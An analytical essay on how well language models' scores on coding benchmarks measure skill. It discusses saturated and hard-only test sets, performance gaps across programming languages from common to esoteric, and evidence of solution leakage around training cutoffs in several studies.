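*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks, with one attempt per task. All six models failed the same 114 tasks, nearly all of which came from two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six | Failed by all six | Failed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Failed by Llama 3.3 70B |
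|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 378 | 318 | 2 | 11 | 32 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 35 | 54 | 100 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (tasks using software libraries) | 148 | 14 | 76 | 109 | 101 |

Sharifloo and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the reference solution could predict these failures. They measured its length, its number of branches, how deeply its code was nested and how often it called other functions. On LiveCodeBench, the best of these measures accounted for 32% of the variation in how many models failed a task. On HumanEval and MBPP they accounted for almost none, but every model solved most of those tasks, so there was little variation to predict. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting accounted for about 15%, which could have been chance.

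Complexity doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks either. In BigCodeBench-Hard, 51% of the tasks were not solved by any model, compared with 20% in LiveCodeBench. Yet the reference solutions in LiveCodeBench are almost twice as long, averaging about 30 lines against 16.

Many of the BigCodeBench-Hard failures came from vague instructions combined with strict tests. For instance, a model might write a table to a file and fail because its column names differed from the ones the tests expected. This may also be why Llama had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard but the most on HumanEval and MBPP. In one network-scanning task, Claude followed convention and skipped two reserved addresses. Llama included every address, as the prompt literally asked, and passed.

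LiveCodeBench also had some failures of this kind. On one problem, the models returned a number where the tests required the same number in quotation marks. The 114 tasks therefore include both hard problems and badly specified ones, and a failure rate does not distinguish between them.

### When nearly every model succeeds

The best models now solve almost all the problems on some tests, including the hard ones. *PerfArena* gave 13 models 33 LeetCode problems from each of the site's three difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all the easy and medium problems, and Astra solved 99% of the hard ones and Opus 97%. Difficulty made more difference to the weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 99% of the easy problems but only 73% of the hard ones.

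This is called saturation, and item response theory shows why it hides the effect of difficulty. For the model with an ability of 1 in the earlier example, raising a problem's difficulty from 0 to 2 lowered the chance of success by 46 points. For a model with an ability of 5, the same change lowers it by only four points, from 99.3% to 95.3%. The effects of other factors shrink in the same way. The leak, for example, added only 1.5 points for a model that could already solve 95% of the problems. A saturated test could show no gap between languages, or between old and new problems, even if language and publication date still mattered on harder work.

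The same 13 models differed much more on PerfArena's other test, which consists of ten programs that need a lot of computation. Their scores ranged from 31.4% to 100%.

The 99% figure also does not show how GPT-6 Astra would do on hard problems it had never seen. PerfArena's LeetCode problems come from a public collection of 1,973 problems with reference solutions, so any of the models could have trained on them. They aren't a random sample of LeetCode either, because the selection favored problems where slow solutions run far longer than fast ones.

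### When the test contains only hard tasks

When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, its designers often respond by keeping only the hardest ones. Sharifloo and colleagues tested six models on one such subset, BigCodeBench-Hard, and each failed between 68% and 77% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99% of HumanEval and 26% of BigCodeBench-Hard. A harder subset leaves room to measure improvement, but its scores are low partly because the designers selected difficult tasks.

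Choosing tasks because a particular model failed them also distorts scores. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem, and a designer tests the first model on 1,000 problems and keeps the roughly 500 it fails. The first model's score on the new benchmark is 0%, while the second scores about 50% and looks much better. If the first model tried the problems again, it would also score about 50%.

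Defining hard problems as those that models fail makes it circular to conclude that models are bad at hard problems. This definition could also hide leakage. Suppose models do worse on new problems only because no solutions have leaked yet. A difficulty measure based on models' failures would rate the new problems as harder, and an analysis that adjusted for it would remove the effect of leakage and wrongly conclude that there was none.

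Researchers can make difficulty estimates less circular by deriving them from one set of models and testing another. Kordi and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models, which they had not used in their estimates, and found that accuracy still fell as estimated difficulty rose. But different models learn from much of the same public text, so a problem that leaked into one set's training data may well have leaked into the other's. Labels that people assigned before any model attempted the problems avoid this circularity, though they are cruder.

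### Do newer models improve more on hard problems?

If newer models were improving mostly on easy problems, a rising average would exaggerate their progress on harder work. Meng and colleagues found no sign of this, and perhaps a small tendency in the other direction. They first looked at tasks from METR, a research group that compares the tasks AI systems can complete with how long those tasks take people. They divided the models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. They then measured how many percentage points per year success rates rose from older to newer models in each period.

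| Time a person needs | Before September 2024 | After September 2024 | After, as predicted by a Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The Rasch model, which assumes a single ability that rises over time, predicts most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones. The newer models had little room to improve on the shortest tasks, while the same rise in ability made a large difference on tasks where their chances of success were near 50%. Only the longest tasks improved clearly faster than the Rasch model predicted, and even that result is hard to interpret because newer models usually ran with newer supporting software, which could have helped them.

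Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, where models write code directly from the problem statement. They estimated the ability of each of the 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, and then used it to predict results on the 350 hard ones:

log-odds of success = αθ + c + δ

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and θ is the ability estimate. Each problem has its own c, which reflects how hard it is, and α is how strongly ability affects success on hard problems. δ applies only to models released since September 2024, and would be zero if those models did as well on hard problems as their other results predicted.

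Meng and colleagues could not reliably estimate α and δ separately from the data, so they tried several fixed values of α. With α = 1, meaning that ability matters as much on hard problems as on the others, δ was about 0.40. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, which would raise the share of hard problems solved from 18% to 25%. Their estimate of α was 0.83, which would make δ about 0.74. The extra gain would disappear only if α were above about 1.22.

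The result depends a good deal on OpenAI's models. With α = 1 and before a small correction for bias, δ was 0.45. It fell to 0.15 when Meng and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, but stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 when they left out any other developer's. The 95% interval excluded zero when they allowed for chance in the choice of problems or individual models, but included zero when they allowed for chance in the choice of developers.

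Leaked solutions don't seem to explain the extra gain. When Meng and colleagues kept only problems published after each model's release, δ rose to 0.67. But that check used about 15% of the data, and the mix of problems may have changed over time. The study also covers only contest problems, and its models, such as o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

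## Do models program less well in less popular languages?

GPT-4o-mini's Codewars scores were far lower in COBOL and Fortran than in Python, but the exercises differed between languages. A matched comparison gives a model the same problems in every language. If the model solves 70% of them in Python and 50% in Rust, the gap cannot be due to harder problems in Rust.

Other differences between languages can still affect scores. Python checks little more than a program's grammar before running it. Rust, Java and C++ have compilers, which translate the whole program first and reject it if, for example, it uses text where a number belongs. Python's whole numbers can be as large as memory allows, while the usual ones in C++ and Java can give wrong results beyond a fixed size. Python also tends to run more slowly, so the same time limit is stricter for it. Each language also needs code to connect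 the tests to the model's program, and an omission in that code can look like a lack of skill in the model.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, tried to keep that connecting code equal. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, which normally tests only Python. The tests for its LeetCode problems call a Python function by name, and doing this in 12 languages would have required separate code for each. They instead converted these problems so that a program in any language reads its input as plain text and prints its answer. Every program is run on the same tests, with six seconds and four gigabytes of memory for each. The conversion seems to have had little effect on Python scores, which were within about three points of the published ones on average. But it requires programs to read text input, which takes more code in Java, C# or Go than in Python, and programs in those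 languages crashed more often.

### Twelve common languages

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 models with downloadable weights on problems published between February and May 2025, and averaged the results of ten runs. The mean score was 48% in Python, about 44% in C++ and Java, and less than 29% in Scala. Individual models differed a lot, as these four show:

| Model | Python | C++ | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Ruby | C# | Scala |
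|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 18.3% | 29.9% | 6.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well in the first six languages. Its lower scores in C# and Scala may partly reflect the test setup. An appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, a version from 2016, and Mono, an old implementation of C#, so code that used newer features of either language would have failed to compile. DeepSeek-R1 still reached 62% in both, so a good score was possible with this setup.

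Knowledge of the language can't explain some gaps. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type annotations, so a model that can write TypeScript can also write JavaScript. The model probably mishandled how to read the input or present the answer, which Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge is a risk of the format.

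### Eight languages on LeetCode

The largest matched comparison, *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), includes two much rarer languages, Erlang and Racket. It gave five models 3,011 LeetCode problems in eight languages, for a total of 120,440 programs. The title refers to the rich getting richer, since programmers may move to the languages that AI writes best. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, solved 79.8% of the problems in Python, 76.8% in Go and 71.2% in Rust, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Two of the other models solved none of the problems in Erlang.

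The counts of errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that the language was not the only obstacle:

| Language | Solved | Wrong answer | Failed to compile | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2,045 | 217 | 0 | 726 |
| JavaScript | 1,942 | 275 | 0 | 781 |
| C++ | 2,067 | 164 | 744 | 13 |
| Java | 2,067 | 157 | 739 | 39 |
| Go | 1,512 | 105 | 1,377 | 7 |
| Rust | 1,560 | 115 | 1,311 | 17 |
| Erlang | 38 | 4 | 2,824 | 145 |
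| Racket | 515 | 94 | 2,184 | 200 |

Gu and colleagues write that failures in popular languages are mostly wrong answers and crashes, while those in rare languages are mostly compile errors. That isn't true of C++ and Java, where about a quarter of all programs failed to compile. This is a high rate for languages that models handle well, and almost exactly the same as the share of programs that crashed in Python and JavaScript. The same problem may have caused both, appearing as a compile error in languages with a compiler and as a crash in those without one.

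The prompt is a likely candidate. LeetCode gives users starter code that names the function its tests will call. The published prompt includes the problem's title and description but apparently not this code, so the models had to guess the name or remember it. The style of the names also varies by language, so Java's "twoSum" is "two-sum" in Racket. A model that has seen thousands of LeetCode solutions in Python will often know the right form there, but it will have seen very few in Racket. Leaving out the starter code may therefore have widened the gap, because the results would depend on how familiar the models were with LeetCode in each language as well as how well they could program in it. The missing code would also help explain how a model could fail all 765 easy problems in Erlang.

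The code that cleaned up the models' answers is a less likely cause. It deleted whole comment lines, debugging statements and any function whose name began with "test", which could break an occasional program but not a quarter of them.

Gu and colleagues also state that they chose newly released problems from 2025 to limit memorization, but this cannot be true of all 3,011 problems. They collected the problems in May and June 2025, and LeetCode adds only a few hundred a year, so the set must be most of its free catalogue, including problems with years of posted solutions. A programmer writing for HackerNoon checked a sample of problems and found that 17.8% of posted solutions were in Python 3 and 0.03% were in Racket. A matched comparison controls for the difficulty of the problems but not for this difference in exposure to their solutions.

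Some of the study's summary figures are also wrong. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored an average of 49.6 points higher in the four more popular languages than in the four less popular ones, but the gap calculated from the model's scores is 30.1 points. The study also reports gaps of up to 95 points on hard problems, which is impossible because the best scores on those problems were around 60%. By the study's own counts, DeepSeek-V3 still did much better in Python than in Racket, by 47 points on easy problems, 67 on medium ones and 55 on hard ones. It solved 13 times as many hard problems in Python as in Racket.

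### Languages with almost no public code

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested languages that the models had hardly seen. Gleam had its first stable release in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available that December. The team translated three benchmarks into both, and Gleam's creator checked a sample of 50 tasks. The prompts included the first line of each function, so the models did not have to guess its name. These are the results on the hardest benchmark, which has 227 tasks:

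| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% | 70.6% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% | 72.6% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% | 31.6% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% | 48.4% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% | 33.0% |
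| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Scores are generally lower in less popular languages, but they don't fall at a steady rate. Java has about 120 times as many repositories as Haskell, yet o3-mini scored only two points lower in Haskell. Racket has about eight times as many as Gleam, and o3-mini's score fell from 52.1% in Racket to almost zero in Gleam. The repository counts date from July 2025, but OpenAI's training cutoff for GPT-4o and o3-mini was October 2023, so these two models had probably seen even less Gleam and MoonBit than the counts suggest.

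A newer model, GPT-5, did no better in Cangjie, a language of the same age. Cangjie appeared in 2024 as the language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translated 248 tasks from HumanEval and ClassEval into Cangjie, and GPT-5 solved 4.8% of them. It solved 50.4% when the prompt included a roughly 2,100-token summary of Cangjie's syntax, and 66.9% when it could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its code.

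The tasks were the same each time, so GPT-5 must have been able to work out many of the solutions that it could not write in Cangjie unaided. With the syntax summary, it solved 96.3% of the HumanEval tasks at least once in ten attempts. HumanEval's Python solutions are widely available online, so GPT-5 may have memorized some of the algorithms, but it still had to write them in Cangjie.

### Languages that are hard on purpose

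Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, found the widest gap. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of five esoteric languages, which programmers invented largely as jokes or puzzles. GPT-5.4 got that score in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter. In these languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest of four difficulty levels.

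Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to a lack of training data, since Python has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many tagged GitHub repositories as these languages. But they would be difficult even for a programmer who knew them well. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them one step at a time. In Befunge-98, the program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can run up, down, left or right. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Finding a subsequence takes a few lines of Python, but in Brainfuck the programmer must also build the arithmetic and the list by hand.

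Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. This isn't convincing, because being good at olympiad mathematics doesn't make it easy to keep track of hundreds of memory steps without a mistake. Sharma and Chopra concede that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as an invented language whose complexity stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies.

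### What compile errors and wrong answers reveal

The way a program fails can help show whether a model doesn't know the language or reasons poorly. A compile error suggests that the model doesn't know the language's rules, while a wrong answer suggests that it chose the wrong method or applied the right one incorrectly.

This works fairly well for Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In the more established languages, syntax errors usually made up less than 10% of failures, although in Java they made up about 30%. In Cangjie, more than four-fifths of the failures without the syntax summary came from using other languages' syntax, such as a Python-style condition without the brackets that Cangjie requires. The summary cut this share to about 30%. Many of the remaining programs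 failed because they called library functions that Cangjie doesn't have, which is also a gap in knowledge but not one that a syntax summary can fix.

The method breaks down for the esoteric languages. GPT-5.4's programs mostly failed to run in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, but in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 more of them ran and gave wrong answers. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to scarcity, saying that models have learned the syntax of Brainfuck and Befunge-98 because those languages are less scarce. But they count fewer repositories for Befunge-98 (86) than for Whitespace (125). The design of the languages is a simpler explanation. Almost any string with matching square brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, whereas an incorrect sequence of blanks stops a Whitespace program from running.

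The same caution applies to ordinary languages. An unused variable stops a Go program from compiling but has no effect in Python. A mistake that a Rust compiler catches may lead to a crash or a wrong answer in Python. Tests can't show whether a program's method was right if it never compiles, so an unknown number of the programs that fail to compile would have given wrong answers anyway.

Ivanova and colleagues found that wrong answers were the most common failure for every model, in Python and in the other languages, and concluded that the main difficulty was the algorithms. But this doesn't show that algorithms cause the gap between languages. Suppose a model gives wrong answers on 30% of problems in both Python and Rust, and its programs also fail to compile on another 15% in Rust. Wrong answers are then the most common failure in both languages, but compile errors account for the whole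 gap. Ivanova and colleagues did find many more compile errors in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python.

### Is popularity the cause?

Popular languages have more public code than rare ones, and they tend to have better documentation and more posted solutions. Model developers also have more reason to train on them. A correlation between popularity and scores doesn't show which of these differences affect the scores.

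Popularity does not predict very well how individual languages rank. R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, but models did better in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons by Giagnorio and colleagues, who attribute this to Lua's closer resemblance to Python. Resemblance can help even in a language that a model has never seen. For example, the body of a MoonBit function for the volume of a cube is the same as in many common languages, so a model given the first line could complete the function without knowing any MoonBit.

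A language's resemblance to another can also mislead a model. Cheng and colleagues repeated their Cangjie test with a correct Python solution in the prompt. When the prompt also included the syntax summary, adding the Python solution lowered GPT-5's score from 50.4% to 37.9%, because the model copied Python habits that the Cangjie compiler rejects. When GPT-5 could run the compiler and correct its errors, the Python solution raised its score from 66.9% to 77.0%.

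Training choices can matter more than the amount of public code. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which Ivanova and colleagues describe as lacking explicit training in multiple languages, solved 64.4% of their problems in Python and 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model of about the same size, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. The amount of Rust on GitHub was the same for both models, so it doesn't explain why the newer one did better in Python but worse in Rust.

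The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data. Giagnorio and colleagues started with the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and trained it on 28.3 million tokens of Gleam code and documentation. They first searched these files for matches with the benchmark tasks and removed any that gave away solutions. The model's score on the hardest Gleam benchmark rose from zero to 12.5%. A separate version trained on 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit reached 25.9%. Fewer than 20% of the remaining failures were syntax errors.

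To add the ability to follow instructions without more training, they then subtracted the basic model's weights from those of the developer's instruction-trained version and added the difference to their own. This raised the scores to 26.1% in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit. The standard instruction-trained model had scored 33.0% in Racket, which has more than 50 times as many repositories as MoonBit. So more code in a language improves a model's skill in it, and a small amount of concentrated training can make up for a lack of popularity. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between, say, Python and Ruby comes from their shares of a full training set.

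Leaked solutions could also favour popular languages, since people post more of them in Python. *Multi-LCB* reports results for different dates, which allows a rough check. On all 1,055 problems, which go back to 2023, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 27 points higher in Python than in Rust. On the problems from February to May 2025, the gap was 26 points. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the gap was 26 points on all the problems and 18 on the recent ones. Leaks may explain part of the smaller model's gap, but both models still did much better in Python on recent problems, whose solutions had little time to leak.

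### How much can the gap shrink?

The HackerNoon article compared five models on 100 LeetCode problems published between October 2025 and February 2026. Elixir, the rarest of its four languages, has about 120,000 public repositories, while Python has 26.5 million.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
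| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |

Gemini 3 Flash did about as well in Elixir as in Python, while its predecessor solved fewer than half as many problems in Elixir. With only 100 problems, a true gap of about ten points could have gone unnoticed. Some solutions may also have leaked into Gemini 3 Flash's training data, because it came out in December 2025, after some of the problems, although Google gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Even so, leaked solutions could hide a large gap only if they helped more in Elixir than in Python, which is unlikely when only 0.05% of the posted solutions in the sample were in Elixir.

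The article mistakenly reports no significant drop from Python to Rust for any model. GPT-5 mini's drop of 13 points exceeds the article's own threshold of about 12.3, which uses the average score of all five models. The same formula with GPT-5 mini's scores gives a threshold of 9.5 points, so the drop is fairly clear.

Even Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer of 321 database problems in Oracle SQL (85.7%) than in MySQL (95.6%), another dialect of the same query language. The other four models scored 10 to 19 percentage points lower in Oracle SQL. Most of these problems predate the models' training cutoffs, and LeetCode has about 15 times as many posted solutions in MySQL as in Oracle SQL, so some of the gap may come from solutions leaking into the training data rather than from weaker knowledge of Oracle's dialect.

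The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, which was tested only on Python, JavaScript and the esoteric languages. GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode scores in *PerfArena* covered seven common languages and were near-perfect, which left little room for a gap between languages. Neither result establishes how well the models of late 2026 write Erlang or Gleam.

Small exercises may also understate the effect of language on everyday work, which depends on libraries and tools too. Gu and colleagues had coding assistants build 17 small web applications with six sets of tools. Applications built with Django, a long-established Python framework, usually worked within three attempts. Those built with another Python combination, the newer FastAPI with Svelte, often took more than five attempts or never worked. The HackerNoon article mentions similar drops outside Python in SWE-bench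 Multilingual, a benchmark of repairs to real projects, but the projects and their tools also differ between languages in that benchmark.

### A confound or a limit of skill?

Whether a language gap makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose one developer reports that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 74.0% in Python, and another reports that DeepSeek-R1 scores 63.1% in Rust. Qwen appears to be 11 points better, but language confounds the comparison. Comparing the models in the same language removes this confound, and Qwen then leads by about 8 points in Python but trails by 15 in Rust.

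Averaging over several languages isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the weights. With equal weights for the 12 languages in *Multi-LCB*, GPT-OSS-120B scores 67.8% and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 64.0%. Qwen would score higher if Python had more than about 60% of the weight. The Python score is more useful than the average to a company that writes only Python, but it is of little use to a company that maintains Rust code.

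A low score in Erlang or Cangjie is evidence against the claim that a model can program in general, and adjusting the score for language would hide a real weakness. A programmer who asks GPT-5 for Cangjie code without giving it further help will mostly get programs that don't compile. GPT-5's results with the syntax summary show that this weakness is narrower than an inability to solve the problems. But a high Python score doesn't reveal the weakness, even if the score is accurate for Python.

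## Why do models do better on older problems?

Models often score higher on problems that have been public for longer, even when the official difficulty is the same. On Codewars people did too, so leaked solutions may not be the only reason. Newer problems could also be harder at the same rating, which is difficulty drift. Or they could call for knowledge that did not exist when the model was trained, such as how a software library works after an update. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

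| Cause | When a model's scores should fall | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked solutions | At the model's own training cutoff | Before the cutoff, the model does better on problems with more copies online |
| Difficulty drift | At the same publication dates for every model, whatever its cutoff | People often do worse as well |
| Outdated knowledge | After the model's own cutoff, on tasks that involve something new | Current documentation in the prompt restores most of the loss |

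A slow decline in performance before the cutoff fits both leakage and drift. Leakage can produce a slow decline because problems published shortly before the cutoff have had little time to spread. A decline that continues after the cutoff points to drift.

Outdated knowledge is unlikely to explain why models score lower on newer contest problems, which require little beyond general algorithms and basic language features. It matters more for programs built on libraries that change often. A model that calls a function by its old name will fail even if its method is right, but its high score on older tasks was still accurate. Documentation can fix this error by giving the model the new name. If the model had instead relied on memorized solutions, documentation couldn't replace them on new problems.

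### Ten out of ten, then none

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the machine-learning engineer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Horace He suspected contamination, since GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for GPT-4 solving all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. If ten successes fell at random among the 20 problems, the probability of all ten landing on the older ones would be 1 in 184,756. But 20 problems from two separate periods could not show why GPT-4 failed on the recent ones. The easy problems might have become harder or changed in format. Without problems from the months in between, it was also impossible to tell whether the successes stopped at the cutoff or declined gradually over two years.

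*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, compared problems published closer together. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Difficulty doesn't normally change that much in a week, although the post doesn't give the number of problems. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest when given only a problem's title. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link, though not necessarily the problem's solution. GPT-4 also did very poorly on OpenAI's own Codeforces test, which used recent problems.

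### Counting mentions on GitHub

Roberts and colleagues published the first large analysis in October 2023. They collected about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to June 2023 and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each write one program per problem. Both models have a training cutoff of September 2021. The researchers recorded the share of test cases that each program passed instead of pass@1, because some problems have more than 500 tests and the share is a finer measure.

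To estimate task exposure, they found the public GitHub repositories that mentioned Codeforces as of July 2023 and counted how often each problem's title or number appeared in them. They called this count GitHub presence. Then they fitted a regression, which estimates how success varies with one factor while holding the others fixed:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(difficulty) + b₂ ln(GitHub presence)

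Here p is the chance of passing a test, and difficulty is the Codeforces rating. All three b's could take different values before and after the cutoff. Raising e to the power of b₁ or b₂ gives an odds ratio. These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-4, before cutoff | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.084 (0.082–0.087) | 0.204 (0.183–0.228) | 0.115 (0.112–0.119) | 0.228 (0.202–0.257) |
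| GitHub presence | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Problems | 6,738 | 1,378 | 6,738 | 1,378 |

Before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions. After the cutoff, the number of mentions made no difference.

This is better evidence of leakage than a plain drop, because old and new problems can differ in many ways, while the regression compares problems from the same period and adjusts for rating. If the link came from leakage, it should stop at the September 2021 cutoff, since GPT-4 can't have learned from copies that didn't exist yet. The link could also have another cause. For example, programmers may post more about clearly worded problems, and clear wording helps a model too. In that case the link should have continued after the cutoff, because programmers would have kept posting about those problems and clear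 wording would still have helped.

The link between mentions and pass rate is small, however. A one-unit rise in the logarithm, or about 2.7 times as many mentions, is associated with 1.045 times the odds of passing. That would raise GPT-4's average pass rate before the cutoff from 37% to 38%. A problem with a thousand times as many mentions would gain about seven percentage points. By comparison, GPT-4's average fell 21 points after the cutoff, to 16%.

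The number of GitHub mentions is useful for detecting leakage, but it doesn't measure how much leakage adds to a score. A mention may not include a solution, and once a model has seen several copies, more may add little. Either leaked solutions caused most of the 21-point fall and the GitHub count captures only part of their effect, or something else changed around the cutoff.

### How firm is the result?

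The evidence for GPT-3.5 is much weaker. Its odds ratio fell only from 1.025 to 1.014, and a change that small could easily be due to chance. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen more problems from after the cutoff than GPT-4 did, but no such explanation is needed.

The intervals are also too narrow for both models. The regression treats every test as an independent trial, but the tests of one problem mostly pass or fail together, so 100 tests carry much less information than 100 problems would. If the true intervals were three times as wide, GPT-4's link before the cutoff would still be clear, but the difference between the two periods would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

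Newer problems also had less time to be mentioned, and the most recent were only weeks old when Roberts and colleagues counted mentions. Titles such as "Garland" and "Alarm Clock" can match unrelated text, and these false matches distort the count more when there are few real mentions. They would push the odds ratio after the cutoff towards 1 even if a link existed.

Two further tests of memory did not support leakage as the explanation. Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, but how often the problem was mentioned on GitHub made no difference to their accuracy. They also asked for the tags that Codeforces attaches to each problem, such as "graphs". GPT-3.5 recalled tags slightly less accurately for problems with more mentions, and GPT-4's recall showed no clear link to mentions. These results are at most weak evidence against leakage, because a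 model can memorize a solution without memorizing the problem's number or tags.

The team also tested Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number without running any code, which makes memory especially useful. On the 765 older puzzles, GPT-4's odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.478. Neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles published after the cutoff, so the link between GitHub presence and success could not be estimated for them. The published table lists an odds ratio of 1.000 for these newer puzzles, but its confidence interval is infinitely wide, so it does not show that GitHub presence had no effect.

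Roberts, Thakur and colleagues revised the work for a conference as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), which uses slightly fewer older problems and reports an odds ratio of 1.044 for GPT-4. They had first concluded that both models were probably exposed to the problems, but in the revision they make that claim only for GPT-4, the one model whose intervals before and after the cutoff don't overlap.

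The revision added Code Llama, which passed less than 1% of the problems, and Google's Code Bison, with an assumed cutoff of February 2023. Code Bison's odds ratio was 1.033 before its cutoff and 1.023 after, but only 217 problems came after, too few to detect a change. More than 1,000 problems fall between GPT-4's cutoff and Code Bison's, and comparing the two models on them could have helped distinguish drift from leakage. Drift would lower both models' scores, while leakage would lower only GPT-4's. Roberts and colleagues did not report Code Bison's results for those problems separately.

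### Where GPT-4 lost the most

Harder problems lowered the models' scores on both sides of the cutoff, but the effect was weaker after it. For GPT-4, doubling the rating multiplied the odds of passing a test by about 0.18 before the cutoff and 0.33 after. The coefficients in the conference version imply these pass rates for a problem with about 150 mentions:

| Codeforces rating | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
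|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 17% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 10% |

The loss was concentrated on easy problems, which is surprising at first because a model that copies from memory should reproduce a hard solution almost as easily as a simple one. Short solutions may be easier to memorize, or GPT-4's score on the hardest problems may already have been too low to fall much.

Wrong programs pass some tests by luck, which keeps pass rates above zero even where the model has no real solution. Codeforces shortens long test inputs on its pages, and Roberts and colleagues left those tests out, so programs far too slow for large inputs could also get full marks. One GPT-4 program for a problem rated 2,800 checked every possible range of a list by brute force and passed every remaining test. Because these passes limit how far scores on hard problems can fall, a general loss of ability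 after the cutoff would show up mostly on easy problems, whatever caused it.

### Did the problems get harder?

Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the mix of difficulty ratings. But they appear to have run the test on proportions instead of numbers of problems, which made the test statistic far too small. They got 0.073, but for 1,378 problems it should be about 100, and anything above 7.8 is significant. The mix of ratings therefore probably did change. This has little effect on the GitHub result, because the regression adjusts for ratings, but it makes the raw averages of 37% and 16% less comparable.

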